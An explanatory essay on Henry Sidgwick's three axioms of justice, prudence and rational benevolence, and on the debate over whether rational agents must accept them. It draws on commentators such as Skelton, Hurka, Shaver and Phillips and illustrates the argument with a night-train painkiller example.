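# Sidgwick's axioms of prudence, justice and rational benevolence, and whether rational agents must accept them

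## The question and the terms it needs

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874, seventh edition 1907), put forward three abstract principles of conduct as self-evident. The axiom of justice is that what is right for one person is right for any similar person in similar circumstances. The axiom of prudence is that when a good occurs in one's life is not in itself a reason to care about it more or less. The axiom of rational benevolence ("benevolence" for short) is that each person ought to regard the good of any other as much as his own, unless it is smaller, less certain or less attainable. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether someone who reasons well could reject these principles, and most of the argument has been about benevolence.

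A woman on a night train has a slight headache and one painkiller left. A stranger across the aisle has a migraine. The tablet would spare her an hour of mild pain or spare him a night of severe pain. It would work as surely for him as for her, her choice makes no difference to anyone else, and the two will never meet again. She knows all this and takes the tablet herself. Many people would call that selfish. It is much less clear whether she has also made a mistake in reasoning, as she would have if she had added up a bill wrongly.

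Sidgwick thought ordinary opinion was on his side about the selfishness. He imagined asking a "plain man" whether it could be morally right to seek his own happiness if this certainly meant sacrificing someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to any third person, and he expected an unhesitating no. But that answer is about moral rightness, and one can call the woman's choice wrong and still deny that it was irrational. Sidgwick's own view ruled out that reply because he equated the right with the rational, as Skelton (2010) notes in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*. Many of his critics have not equated the two.

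### Sidgwick and the three methods

Sidgwick was born in 1838 in Skipton, Yorkshire, where his father was headmaster of the grammar school. He went to Trinity College, Cambridge, and never left the university. He gave up his fellowship in 1869 because it required him to subscribe to the doctrines of the Church of England, which he could no longer do in good conscience. From 1883 he was Knightbridge Professor of Moral Philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), his book *The Methods of Ethics* in many ways marked the culmination of the classical utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and it set the agenda for most of the twentieth-century debates.

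This is an odd culmination for a book that Sidgwick wrote to examine several "methods of ethics", not to argue for utilitarianism. He used "method" to mean any rational procedure for working out what an individual ought to do, and he thought the procedures people actually use reduce mainly to three. Under egoism, each person ought to seek his own greatest happiness. Under the form of intuitionism that adopts the rules of common-sense morality, certain kinds of action, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, are right in themselves, largely apart from their consequences. Under utilitarianism, each person ought to do whatever produces the most happiness overall, counting everyone's.

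On the train, the egoist keeps the tablet unless guilt would spoil her night, while the utilitarian hands it over. Common-sense morality gives a less definite answer. It includes a duty of kindness to strangers, but Sidgwick admitted that this duty, as people ordinarily recognise it, seems to fall somewhat short of his axiom of rational benevolence.

Sidgwick observed that ordinary people use all these methods "in more or less confused combination", but he postulated that when two methods conflict, one must be modified or rejected. He never found adequate grounds for rejecting egoism. He called the result the dualism of practical reason, meaning that reason supports both egoism and benevolence, the two can conflict, and no higher principle decides between them. According to Schultz (2020), in *Sidgwick, Henry (1838–1900)*, this conclusion and Sidgwick's religious doubts led him to view his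 own results as largely destructive.

### Reasons, a person's good, and self-evidence

In everyday speech, a reason can be whatever moved somebody to act, as when the woman's headache is the reason she took the tablet. Philosophers in this debate usually mean a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves anyone. In this sense, the stranger's migraine may be a reason for her to give up the tablet even if it does not move her. Sidgwick relied on the same distinction when he remarked that a person deliberating cannot ordinarily treat his lack of motive as a reason not to do what he otherwise judges reasonable.

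Most reasons are what philosophers now call pro tanto reasons, which count in favour of an act but can be outweighed. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick never clearly grasped the related notion of a duty that holds other things equal, and that this weakens both his attack on common-sense rules and his defence of his own principles.

Reasons also form chains. Someone gets up early to stay healthy, and perhaps wants health in order to be happy. An ultimate reason is one where the chain stops. Sidgwick found three that people widely accept: happiness, excellence or perfection, and duty laid down by unconditional rules. Happiness gives two of the methods, one in which the agent seeks only his own happiness and one in which he seeks everyone's.

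A person's good, or well-being, is what makes his life go well for him, which need not be what he happens to want. Sidgwick defines a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire if he could foresee, and adequately imagine, all the consequences of every course open to him. He reached this definition by revising Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. A man may desire champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or revenge when reconciliation is in his true interest, and what he desires may disappoint him when he gets it. Defining his good as whatever he would desire if he knew exactly what having it would be like still leaves out the after-effects. Adding that he must never come to regret his choice is not enough either, because some ways of living blunt the desires themselves, and a man may die satisfied with the life of "a contented pig" when he could have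 been something better.

Sidgwick thought this definition admissible but noticed that it consists entirely of facts about hypothetical desires and contains no "ought". He preferred to say that my good on the whole is what I should desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider. His definition of good on the whole, as distinct from my own good, replaces that last condition with an equal concern for all existence.

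Much of the later difficulty comes from the difference between these two definitions. The woman on the train can agree that handing over the tablet would produce more good on the whole. On Sidgwick's definition, she is only agreeing about what she would rationally want if she were equally concerned for everyone, and it still has to be shown that she must have that concern.

Sidgwick answered that the principle needs no proof because it is self-evident. A proposition is self-evident if a person can justifiably believe it by reflecting on it, without inferring it from other beliefs. He compared the principle to the mathematical axiom that equals added to equals make equals. A self-evident proposition may not be obvious, since seeing that it is self-evident can take long reflection. Many propositions that seem obvious also turn out to need support from other beliefs, including, in Sidgwick's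 view, "I ought to speak the truth".

Sidgwick thought that intuitions of this kind could be mistaken. As Skelton stresses, when Sidgwick called a judgement intuitive he meant only that its truth is apparently known immediately, and he thought the history of philosophy was full of propositions that people had affirmed as self-evident and later agreed were false. He therefore set four conditions for a candidate axiom: clarity, careful reflection, consistency and the absence of unexplained dissent. He still appealed to self-evidence because a chain of justification from one "ought" to another must either end in something known directly or never end.

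The term "intuitionism" can be confusing because it has two senses here. Sidgwick rejected the intuitionism that takes common-sense rules as axioms, but he was an intuitionist about knowledge because he thought we grasp a few first principles directly. He believed these principles supply the foundation utilitarianism needs.

### Three senses of "must accept"

The claim that rational agents must accept an axiom can mean at least three things:

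1. (Truth) The axiom is true whether or not anyone believes it.
2. (Rationality) Anyone who understands the axiom and denies it is irrational.
3. (Motivation) Belief in the axiom moves anyone who holds it to act on it.

Suppose that benevolence is true. The woman on the train has read the arguments on both sides, understands the axiom and comes down against it. She is mistaken, but perhaps only as a careful juror is mistaken who acquits a guilty man because the evidence was thin. Her reasoning need have no fault in it, so the truth claim can hold without the rationality claim. Now suppose instead that the axiom is as plain as the one about equals, and that nobody could understand it and deny it without irrationality. The woman understands it, assents to it, and swallows the tablet without a pang. Her beliefs are in perfect order and they have not moved her, so the rationality claim can hold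 without the motivation claim. (Motivation is no evidence of truth either. People raised on a false moral code may act on it very reliably.)

Sidgwick held the truth claim, and with it what philosophers now call moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone feels, wants or believes. He wrote that to approve of conduct morally is to be convinced that it "cannot, without error, be disapproved by any other mind". He also said that if I judge correctly that something ought to be done, all rational beings "who judge truly of the matter" must judge the same way. That qualification leaves room for a rational being who judges falsely.

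Sidgwick was more guarded about rationality than the word "axiom" suggests. On his account, if another person denies what I affirm, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in his mind than in mine, I should fall back into neutrality for the time being. Someone who understands the axiom of benevolence and denies it might therefore not simply be a bad reasoner, but a person whose dissent should worry those who accept it. Other people claim to have no notion of moral obligation at all. Sidgwick suspected that many of them really object to duties that ignore consequences, and do recognise some end as reasonable for everyone. He admitted that he did not know how to impart the notion to anyone who truly lacked it.

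The motivation claim could mean that a belief supplies some motive to act, or that it supplies enough motive to produce action. Sidgwick accepted only the first, weaker version. He thought that in a rational being as such, the judgement that something ought to be done brings with it an impulse to do it, but that in human beings this impulse competes with others and is perhaps not usually the strongest. On this view, the woman who assents without any pang is not responding as a rational being should, while a woman who assents, feels the pull, and takes the tablet anyway is a familiar case.

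Sidgwick observed that we cannot help believing what we see to be true, but we often fail to do what we see to be right. People also constantly ask why they should do what they see to be right, while nobody asks why he should believe what he sees to be true. Sidgwick granted that some people, in some moods, are asking for encouragement because they lack the inclination to act. But he thought the main cause was that people hold several ultimate principles at once, so an answer drawn from one leaves the question open from the standpoint of another. The woman may see clearly that benevolence requires her to give up the tablet and still ask why she should, because she is asking as an egoist.

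### Whether reason judges ends

On the view associated with David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, the woman has made no mistake in reasoning, because reason, understood as the judgement of truth and falsehood, "can never of itself be any motive to the Will", in a line Sidgwick quotes. Thinking can still influence conduct by revealing new means to what a person already wants, or by bringing to mind facts, especially likely consequences, that rouse new desires and aversions. On this view, what we experience as a conflict between reason and desire is a conflict among desires.

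This leaves room only for instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to whatever ends one has, without judging the ends themselves. If the woman had wanted to relieve the stranger and had absent-mindedly thrown the tablet away, she would have failed by this standard. But she did not want to relieve him. A vivid description of migraine might change that, but if it did not, a follower of Hume would have no other grounds for calling her irrational.

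The opposing view is that rationality is also substantive, meaning that ends themselves can be reasonable or unreasonable. Sidgwick held this view, and it fits the ordinary idea of wisdom as he described it, taking the right means to the best ends. All three axioms depend on rejecting the claim that "ought" merely reports somebody's feelings, and he attacked that claim first. If "truth ought to be spoken" meant only that I approve of truth-speaking, then another person's "truth ought not to be spoken" would report only their disapproval, and these two contradictory sentences would both be true.

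Sidgwick recognised that this works only against a crude opponent. A more careful one says that we have grounds to assert only our approval, much as a man who calls the air sweet will, if challenged, retreat to saying that he likes it. Sidgwick replies with a case in which an argument changes someone's moral opinion. A habitually truthful man becomes convinced that in his peculiar circumstances it would be right to lie. He still feels a repugnance to lying, but it is quite different from the feeling he had when he thought the lie wrong, so the earlier feeling must have involved a conviction he no longer holds. Sidgwick thought that sympathy with other people's feelings could not explain the difference, since a person can hold to a new moral belief against the sympathies of his whole society. This evidence is introspective, and he said openly that each person must in the end settle the question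 by reflecting on his own judgements. The argument will not persuade someone who reflects and finds only feelings.

His other argument starts from something a follower of Hume already accepts. When a physician says, "If you wish to be healthy you ought to rise early," Sidgwick pointed out, the "ought" implies more than that early rising is indispensable to health. It also implies that it is unreasonable to adopt an end and refuse the indispensable means. An objector may answer that this is impossible rather than unreasonable, because anyone who refuses the means has stopped wanting the end. But Sidgwick distinguished adopting an end from desiring it. Adopting an end is closer to making a resolution, and people often break resolutions without cancelling them. So even instrumental rationality involves a requirement that a person can violate, and this requirement is not itself a desire.

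That gets Sidgwick less far than he needs. Someone can accept that reason requires consistency between ends and means, but deny that it requires anything more of the ends themselves. A harder case for that position is the man who neglects his own happiness because he does not care about it. He breaks no rule about means, since happiness is not among his ends, but as Sidgwick remarked, we do not all look on him with indifference. If the woman on the train is beyond criticism because reason sets no requirements on ends, then so is a man who cares nothing for any pain he will suffer after next Tuesday, and reason requires neither prudence nor benevolence.

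## 1874–1907: Sidgwick's three axioms and his tests for them

Sidgwick's case that reason sets requirements on ends fills only a few pages, in the third section of Book III, chapter xiii. By then he had examined the rules of common-sense morality one by one and found no axiom among them. He wanted principles with real content, and he had just warned against "sham-axioms", which look certain only because they are tautologies. Shaver, in *Sidgwick’s Axioms and Consequentialism*, lists some that Sidgwick mocked, such as "we ought to give every man his own", which is empty if a man's own is simply whatever others ought to give him. Sidgwick thought genuine axioms were too abstract to show what anyone ought to do in a particular case, so we need some other method to work out particular duties.

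### Justice: the same verdict when people change places

The axiom of justice comes from thinking about the members of a class, and Sidgwick argues that anyone who judges an act right for himself implicitly accepts it. Most people know the idea as the Golden Rule, "Do to others as you would have them do to you", but he thinks that formula is too loose, because a man might want help in wrongdoing and be willing to give it in return. The formula also makes no allowance for relevant differences between people, such as those that permit a surgeon to cut open a patient but not the reverse.

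He therefore settled on a negative version. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B in that way merely because they are two different individuals. There must be some difference in their natures or circumstances that gives a reasonable ground. In symbols, let V(A, B) be the verdict, right or wrong, on A's treating B in a certain way. If A and B and their circumstances are alike in every respect that could reasonably matter, then

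V(A, B) = V(B, A).

In *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, Skelton (2008) takes this to exclude any ground that refers to a particular individual, for example by a proper name, a place or the word "I". So the woman on the train cannot justify keeping the tablet by saying that the headache is hers. But she can hold that whoever has the last tablet may keep it, as long as she would accept the same verdict if the stranger had the tablet and she had the migraine.

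Sidgwick wrote that, strictly, the axiom of justice only puts the burden of proof on a man who treats someone else in a way he would complain about if it were done to him. He saw the same principle in the courts, where justice requires officials to apply general rules impartially. He thought it was limited there too, because applying rules impartially does not settle which rules to have.

### Prudence: equal weight for all times

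For prudence, Sidgwick turned from a class and its members to a quantity and its parts, where the quantity is a person's good on the whole and the parts are the goods of the different moments of his life. He found the traditional maxim that one ought to aim at one's own good unhelpful, because it is a tautology if "good" means what one ought to aim at. Adding "on the whole" suggested a principle that is not a tautology, which Sidgwick stated as "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now".

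Suppose that a man's life contains goods g₁, g₂, … at successive times, and that he compares possible lives by a weighted sum:

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

The axiom then requires all the weights w₁, w₂, … to be equal. Sidgwick allowed discounting for uncertainty, so if the man has a 60 per cent chance of a pleasure of size 10 next year, he may count it as 6 today. He cannot discount a certain pleasure merely because it is a year away. Sidgwick also allowed that a week ten years from now may matter more than a week now if the man's means or capacity for happiness will have grown, because the good is then larger, though its weight is the same. The axiom applies to pleasure and to any other account of a person's good on which its parts belong to different moments of his life.

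A man who cares about his pain on Monday but ignores all pain after next Tuesday violates the axiom of prudence, because he gives different times different weight. If he never cared about his own happiness, he would not violate it, because he would give every time the same weight, zero. Hurka thinks Sidgwick must have meant something stronger, a positive instruction to pursue one's own good. He argues that a merely negative principle would hardly deserve the name "prudence", and in the third and fourth editions Sidgwick described the axiom as the principle on which rational egoism is based.

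By the seventh edition, however, Sidgwick said only that the axiom is implied in rational egoism. Skelton reads this as a deliberate correction. On his account, Sidgwick had noticed that he was claiming to give egoism a basis when he had not done so, and equal concern for all times suits a utilitarian just as well. The section supports this reading, since Sidgwick introduces the ban on time preference with the words "All that the principle affirms". But in the next chapter he inconsistently restates prudence as a precept to seek one's own good on the whole.

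### Benevolence: equal weight for all persons

In the first edition, according to Hurka, Sidgwick derived benevolence from a claim about one's own good, as a kind of corollary. Later editions give it a separate argument. We form the idea of universal good, Sidgwick says, just as we form the idea of one person's good, by comparing and integrating the goods of all human, or all sentient, beings. Two propositions then seem self-evident to him:

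1. No individual's good is more important than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other.
2. A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, so far as he can attain it, and not merely at a part of it.

From these he deduces the axiom of benevolence, which he states as what each person is "morally bound" to do. If G₁, G₂, … are now the goods of different people, the axiom can be written like the last one:

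U = v₁G₁ + v₂G₂ + …, with all the weights v₁, v₂, … equal.

Each G is itself a sum over the times in one person's life, so a unit of good counts the same whoever has it and whenever it comes.

Skelton points out that the first premise implies nothing about how anyone should act, so the woman on the train can accept it and remain an egoist. The second premise rules out egoism. But on Skelton's reconstruction, the conclusion adds little to the second premise except the word "morally", and for Sidgwick "morally bound" and "rationally bound" meant the same thing. So anyone who doubts benevolence is likely to doubt the second premise too, and the deduction gives them no new reason to change their mind.

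Hurka objects that defending benevolence by its parallel with prudence assumes we already know which wholes matter. The parallel is that caring more about my good than about yours looks like caring more about today than about tomorrow, since both favour one part of a whole over a similar part. But a person's pleasures and pains also make up a whole, the total of his feelings, and nobody thinks it irrational to seek the pleasures and avoid the pains. An egoist can say that the whole made up of all people's good is equally irrelevant to what he should do.

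Sidgwick explained why his axiom differs from the common-sense duty of kindness: even for the sake of universal good, each person ought mainly to look after a limited number of people, chiefly those closest to him. He added that benevolence may be "self-limiting", because aiming directly at universal good is not always the best way to bring it about. This might explain why a parent should attend first to her own children. It does not excuse the woman on the train, because her choice affects only two people.

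### What equal weights leave open

Suppose I can choose between option A, which gives me 5 units of good and a stranger none, and option B, which gives me 3 and the stranger 4.

| Option | Me | Stranger | Sum | Better-off person | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If prudence means giving equal weight to all times, it doesn't decide between A and B, which differ in who benefits, not when. If my 5 came next year and my 3 today, prudence would rule out choosing B merely because its benefit comes sooner. An egoist chooses A, because 5 is more than 3. Benevolence favours B, because I lose 2 and the stranger gains 4. Justice permits me to choose either, provided I accept that the stranger may make the same choice when it is his turn. If we each choose once, we get 5 each when both choose A and 7 each when both choose B, but the axiom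 of justice doesn't require me to make that comparison.

The verdict for B depends on more than equal weights, because the two formulas above also add the two people's amounts together. Equal weighting strictly requires only that swapping the two people makes no difference, so that 5 for me and 0 for the stranger is exactly as good as 0 for me and 5 for him. That does not settle how A compares with B. If I add, B wins by 7 to 5. If I look only at whoever is better off, A wins by 5 to 4, and this odd rule also gives the same result whichever of us that person is. If I look only at whoever is worse off, B wins by 3 to 0, and it would still win if it gave the stranger just 1, although its sum would then be only 4, less than A's 5.

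The train case requires no addition. Suppose the tablet is worth 1 to the woman and 8 to the stranger. Equal weighting makes her getting 1 exactly as good as his getting 1, and his getting 8 is plainly better than his getting 1. Sidgwick's shortest version of the axiom, that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to the greater good of another, covers such a case directly. To favor B in the table, one also has to weigh my loss of 2 against the stranger's gain of 4 and ignore how much each of us starts with, which amounts to adding.

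Sidgwick assumed from the start that goods can be added, when he described a person's good as a "Mathematical or Quantitative Whole" and universal good as something we reach by integrating the goods of individuals. Skelton observes that a duty to aim at good generally does not immediately tell us to produce as much of it as possible. He finds the missing principle in Sidgwick's lectures, published posthumously in 1902. There Sidgwick calls it self-evident that we should prefer the greater quantity of pleasure, and he counts a larger sum of milder pleasures as the greater quantity by definition. To get from benevolence to utilitarianism, Sidgwick needed one more premise, that happiness is the only ultimate good, which he argued for in the next chapter of *The Methods of Ethics*.

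### Four tests for a self-evident principle

Two chapters before stating the axioms, Sidgwick had set out his four conditions in full. A proposition that seems self-evident and meets all of them completely has the highest certainty we can attain:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. Its self-evidence stands up to careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other propositions one accepts as self-evident.
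4. Nobody denies it whom one has no more reason to suspect of error than oneself.

Hurka takes the second condition to mean that a person should make sure the proposition really seems self-evident to him, since if the condition established self-evidence by itself, the others would be unnecessary. Sidgwick thought this harder than it sounds, because habit and strong feeling can both produce something that looks like an intuition. For example, most people see what is polite as quickly as they see what is right, but on reflection they admit that the custom of polite society is the final authority on politeness. He suspected that some of our moral rules have the same kind of source.

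Promise-keeping shows how Sidgwick used the tests. Almost everyone agrees that people ought to keep their promises, as long as the rule doesn't specify exactly when. Hurka recounts one of Sidgwick's hard cases, in which circumstances have changed radically and the person I promised has died, so he cannot release me. People disagree about whether I am still bound. If we add enough exceptions to settle such cases, the rule becomes so complicated that it no longer seems self-evident or commands general agreement. The rule against lying has the same problem with lies told to a child or an invalid for her own good. Sidgwick thought we could decide when such lies are permissible only by weighing their good and bad effects.

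Sidgwick also faulted common-sense rules for conflicting with one another, as when I can keep a promise of secrecy only by lying. He held that such a conflict proves that at least one of the rules needs qualifying. He concluded that promise-keeping and truth-telling need some further justification, not that they aren't duties.

Sidgwick was far less thorough with his own axioms, as both Skelton and Hurka complain. None of the three is as clear as he needed it to be. The axiom of justice refers to a "reasonable ground" for treating people differently but, as Skelton notes, never defines it. Prudence is precise about time but leaves open what is good in a life, and people who accept it for one kind of good may reject it for another. Benevolence leaves unclear how to measure good generally. Hurka mentions that Sidgwick saw a choice between total and average good. Twenty people with 5 units each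 have more good in total than ten people with 8 each, but less on average. Sidgwick also admitted that he could compare even his own pleasures only roughly, yet he did not treat that as an objection to a theory that tells us to maximise pleasure.

Sidgwick reflected carefully on all three axioms, and they still seemed self-evident to him. The test is introspective, so he could hardly have offered other evidence. He did remark in passing that no theory about the origin of moral beliefs had claimed to discredit these axioms.

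Whether the axioms pass the consistency test depends on what prudence means. Justice is compatible with both other axioms, and equal weight for all times is compatible with equal weight for all persons, as the double sum shows. But if prudence requires pursuing one's own greatest good whatever happens to anyone else, it conflicts with benevolence in the choice between A and B. Sidgwick's worry was about that stronger claim. In a note to the same chapter, which G. E. Moore quotes in chapter 3 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Sidgwick grants that a man may admit benevolence is self-evident and still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness. So the three axioms can pass this test and still leave his larger problem unsolved.

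### Whether others agreed

To meet the fourth test, Sidgwick appealed mainly to earlier philosophers. He said he would have been less confident in his axioms if they had not substantially agreed with the moralists who had searched most earnestly for genuine intuitions. One of these was Samuel Clarke, an English theologian of the early eighteenth century. The first of Clarke's two "rules of righteousness" that Sidgwick drew on, Equity, is very close to the axiom of justice. It holds that if I judge it reasonable for another person to do something for me, I thereby declare it reasonable for me to do the same for him in a similar case.

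Clarke's other rule is that every rational creature ought to do all the good it can to its fellow creatures, because it is always most reasonable to choose the greatest good. Sidgwick saw that this might be a tautology, since Clarke defined good as what it is "fit and reasonable" to do. He thought it was not, because Clarke also used "good" to mean the welfare and happiness of individuals, so the rule says something substantive, that each person should aim at other people's welfare.

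Sidgwick also appealed to Immanuel Kant for support. He regarded the axiom of justice as the basis of Kant's rule that one should act only on a maxim one can will to be a universal law. He also found something like benevolence in Kant's view that the happiness of other people is an ultimate end of virtuous action. But Kant recognised a duty to seek one's own happiness only as part of the happiness of mankind. Here Sidgwick sided with Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop and moral philosopher, who had called one's own happiness "a manifest obligation". Sidgwick took this obligation to hold independently of one's relations to other people, so the view he took from Butler was closer to egoism than to equal concern for all times.

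The agreement with Kant is weaker than it looks. O'Neill (2001), in *Sidgwick on Practical Reason*, argues that what Sidgwick called "the Kantian maxim" is only a demand to accept the same verdict for everyone in similar circumstances. Kant's own test is whether I can will that everyone act on my principle. An egoist can easily grant that others may choose as he does, and the weaker principle does not require that he be able to will that they all do so. As part of a wider charge that the axioms shift between a weak and a strong sense, Hurka adds that Kant accepted benevolence only as one duty that others can outweigh. He also objects that two philosophers are hardly a serious test of general agreement.

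The egoist also dissented, and Sidgwick took him seriously. The fourth test seems to require Sidgwick to suspend judgement about benevolence, and Skelton asks why he did not. Shaver answers that both the second premise and the conclusion carry the same unstated condition, "from the point of view of the universe". An egoist can then accept the whole argument and decline to take up that point of view. Hurka replies that Sidgwick used the phrase only twice in the main text and never in the axiom, and that an axiom with this condition gives no guidance to anyone who has not been told to adopt that point of view. Shaver's reading makes it easier for the axiom to pass the fourth test, but it also means that the woman on the train can understand and accept benevolence and still keep the tablet without violating anything.

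### Self-evidence or fit with common sense

How much such disagreement matters depends on what Sidgwick thought justifies a moral principle. The American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), took him to be using something like Rawls's own method of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our considered judgements about cases until they fit together. On this reading, Sidgwick defends utilitarianism by showing that it makes better sense of common-sense morality than its rivals do. Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian, replied in 1974 that Sidgwick rests his case on self-evident propositions. But Skelton finds Singer wavering about whether agreement with common sense gives those propositions further support.

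Skelton argues that it lends none. Sidgwick wrote that the philosopher's job is to tell people "what they ought to think, rather than what they do think". He also held that even if the common-sense rules formed a complete and coherent code, they would look like an accidental collection until someone found a rational principle behind them. Neither remark fits the view that coherence is enough.

The difficulty for Skelton is Book IV of the *Methods*, where Sidgwick argues at length that utilitarianism systematises common-sense morality. Skelton explains this using an 1879 article in which Sidgwick distinguishes what justifies a first principle from what can lead a particular person to accept it. Suppose someone believes that we should avoid the pain of all rational beings. We might ask him why rationality should make any difference to how bad a pain is, and so bring him to believe that we should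 avoid all pain. He now sees that the narrower belief he started from depended on the wider one all along. On Skelton's account, Sidgwick argues in the same way in Book IV, starting from rules that believers in common-sense morality already accept but not using those rules as evidence for utilitarianism.

Roger Crisp, Shaver and Bart Schultz defend a position between these two, on which self-evidence provides most of the justification for an axiom but agreement with common sense can raise our confidence further. The text gives this some support, since Sidgwick asks the reader to consult both his own moral consciousness and the common sense of mankind when examining the common-sense rules. Skelton replies that the fourth test is purely negative, so that disagreement lowers confidence in an axiom but agreement does not raise it. This seems to fit the wording of the test, in which Sidgwick calls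 the absence of disagreement an "indispensable negative condition" of certainty.

The choice between these readings affects how far common sense counts against the axiom of benevolence. If fit with common sense is evidence, the widespread belief that people may favour themselves and their families counts directly against the axiom. If Skelton is right, the belief counts only to the extent that it leads competent people to deny the axiom after careful reflection. Sidgwick expected his "plain man" to accept the axiom but, as Hurka remarks, gave no evidence for that.

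## 1874–1907: Why Sidgwick could not make benevolence binding on the egoist

The egoist gave Sidgwick far more trouble than the plain man did. Rational egoism is the view that a person has reason to promote only his own good on the whole. This restriction to his own good goes beyond the axiom of prudence, which concerns only how to weigh the different times in a life. So when Sidgwick writes in his concluding chapter of reconciling "the maxim of Prudence" with benevolence, he must mean egoism.

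In a lecture note published after his death, Sidgwick explained how he came to take egoism so seriously. He began as a follower of Mill, who taught him both that each man does seek his own happiness and that each man ought to seek the general happiness. When he saw how much these aims differed, he imagined putting a dilemma to Mill. Either a sacrifice is for my own happiness or it is not, and if it is not, why should I make it? Someone might make it from sheer habit, but such a hero, "however admirable, was certainly not a philosopher". Kant's principle did not help, since an egoist could accept it too. Butler was the only moralist Sidgwick found who openly granted authority both to conscience and to reasonable self-love.

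### The argument addressed to the egoist

Sidgwick could not derive benevolence from other premises and still treat it as a first principle, because those premises would then be the real first principles. But to argue with the egoist, he had to address what the egoist already believed. He used the approach of his 1879 article, *The establishment of ethical first principles*, which starts from what the person already accepts but does not make the truth of the new principle depend on it. He also used this approach with believers in common-sense morality. With the egoist, he had to grant that the egoist's principle had some validity and then show him that it was only part of a wider one.

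In Book IV of the *Methods*, Sidgwick finds that his argument for benevolence works on some egoists and not on others. An egoist who says that nature designed him to seek his own happiness is claiming that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, as well as good for him. Sidgwick can then point out that this man's happiness cannot be a more important part of that good than anyone else's equal happiness, and so bring him to accept universal happiness as the end.

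A more modest egoist says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end. He makes no claim about the good of the universe that Sidgwick could extend to other people's happiness. Sidgwick concedes that nobody can prove to this man that the difference between his own happiness and another's "is not for him all-important". One can appeal to his sympathies, or show him that benevolence would make him happier, but the second gives him a reason to promote the general happiness only as a means to his own. Moore would soon argue that the modest position contradicts itself.

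Even someone who makes the larger claim may be able to stop short of equal concern. In *Symposium on David Phillips's Sidgwickian Ethics*, where Phillips debates his book with Roger Crisp, Robert Shaver and Anthony Skelton, he describes a person who accepts that everybody's happiness is good and gives everybody some reason to promote it, but who also thinks each of us should promote our own happiness three times as much as anyone else's. In the earlier choice between A (5 units for me, none for the stranger) and B (3 for me, 4 for the stranger), this person would choose A, scoring it at 15 and B at 13. He can still agree that, from the point of view of the universe, nobody's good matters more than anyone else's.

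Shaver replies that Sidgwick thought he had eliminated extra principles of this kind when he examined common-sense morality. This reply depends on whether the examination was fair, and Shaver largely accepts Phillips's case that it was not. If Phillips is right, Sidgwick has given this egoist a reason to care about other people, but no reason to care about them as much as about himself.

### The distinction between one person and another

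Sidgwick did not think the modest egoist was just being stubborn, because common sense holds that the distinction between any one individual and any other is "real and fundamental". Each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in an important way in which they are not concerned with the quality of anyone else's. The woman on the train, for example, will feel her own headache but not the stranger's migraine, however well she understands it. Sidgwick did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not determine a person's ultimate end.

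Phillips turns the remark into an argument with two premises:

1. Each person is really and fundamentally distinct from everyone else.
2. If that is so, I ought to care about how my own life goes in a fundamentally important way in which I ought not to care about how other people's lives go.

He finds the second premise compelling in itself, and illustrates it with a case from Crisp. You must go through one of two doors or suffer an extremely painful electric shock. Door A gives you a milder but still significant shock, while door B gives an equally strong shock to a stranger you can't see instead. Crisp thinks you surely have a strong reason to choose B, because it is so much better for you.

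Shaver does not share this intuition. He suspects that the second premise comes close to asserting the argument's conclusion, that I have a special reason to care about my own states. He also objects that the argument works better for pleasures and pains than for other goods. On some accounts, how my children fare after my death may matter to my good, but I will not experience it. Phillips grants that the premise is less compelling for such goods.

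Phillips also says that the conclusion does not establish egoism. It supports only an agent-relative reason, one that refers back to the person who has it, as "because it is my pain" does. I could have such a reason and also an agent-neutral reason, one that is the same for everyone, to relieve pain wherever it occurs. Egoism requires the further claim that there are no agent-neutral reasons, and the fact that people are distinct does not support that claim.

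Shaver thinks Sidgwick never meant to prove egoism this way. In an 1889 article, Sidgwick called the utilitarian position tenable too, because he could not show the practical importance of the distinction to anyone who refused to admit it. On this account, the egoist and the utilitarian respond differently to the same fact, and neither can refute the other. Sidgwick noticed that one could also ask the egoist why he should care about his own future, but did not pursue the question.

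### Whether duty pays

The dualism of practical reason consists of two principles, each of which purports to settle what a person has most reason to do:

- (Egoism) Each person has most reason to do whatever will bring him the greatest happiness over his life as a whole.
- (Benevolence) Each person has most reason to do whatever will bring the greatest happiness on the whole, counting everyone's equally.

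They agree in every case only if whatever is best for everyone is also best for the person who has to do it. When I choose B over A, I lose 2 units, so egoism will favour B only if choosing it also brings me a reward worth more than 2, or if choosing A would bring me a penalty greater than 2. Sidgwick and other utilitarians called such rewards and penalties sanctions. For Sidgwick, a sanction is adequate if it is large enough to make duty the agent's interest, whether or not it matches what he deserves.

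Sidgwick first considered the sanctions of law, public opinion and conscience. He thought that in any tolerable society, people who do their duty to others generally benefit from it. But experience cannot show that this always happens, and the more carefully he examined the sanctions, the harder he found it to believe. No policeman will make the woman on the train give up her medicine, and her friends need never hear that she kept it. Her conscience may trouble her less than the headache would.

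A strict utilitarian finds it harder to reconcile duty with self-interest than someone who keeps to ordinary morality, because utilitarianism demands larger sacrifices. When it requires him to break a rule that most people accept, public disapproval discourages him from doing his duty. He will naturally want to reform the law, public opinion and moral education until duty and self-interest coincide. Sidgwick thought such reforms would be very valuable, but they do not affect what a consistent egoist should do today.

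Some utilitarians, Mill among them, seemed to hope that sympathy would close the gap. Sidgwick went a long way with them. He thought no imprudence was more flagrant than ordinary selfishness, because a man who constantly attends to himself soon tires of his pleasures and misses the satisfaction of helping people he loves. Most people would be happier if they cultivated more sympathy than they do. (He admitted in a footnote that a few thoroughly selfish people seem happier than most of the unselfish.)

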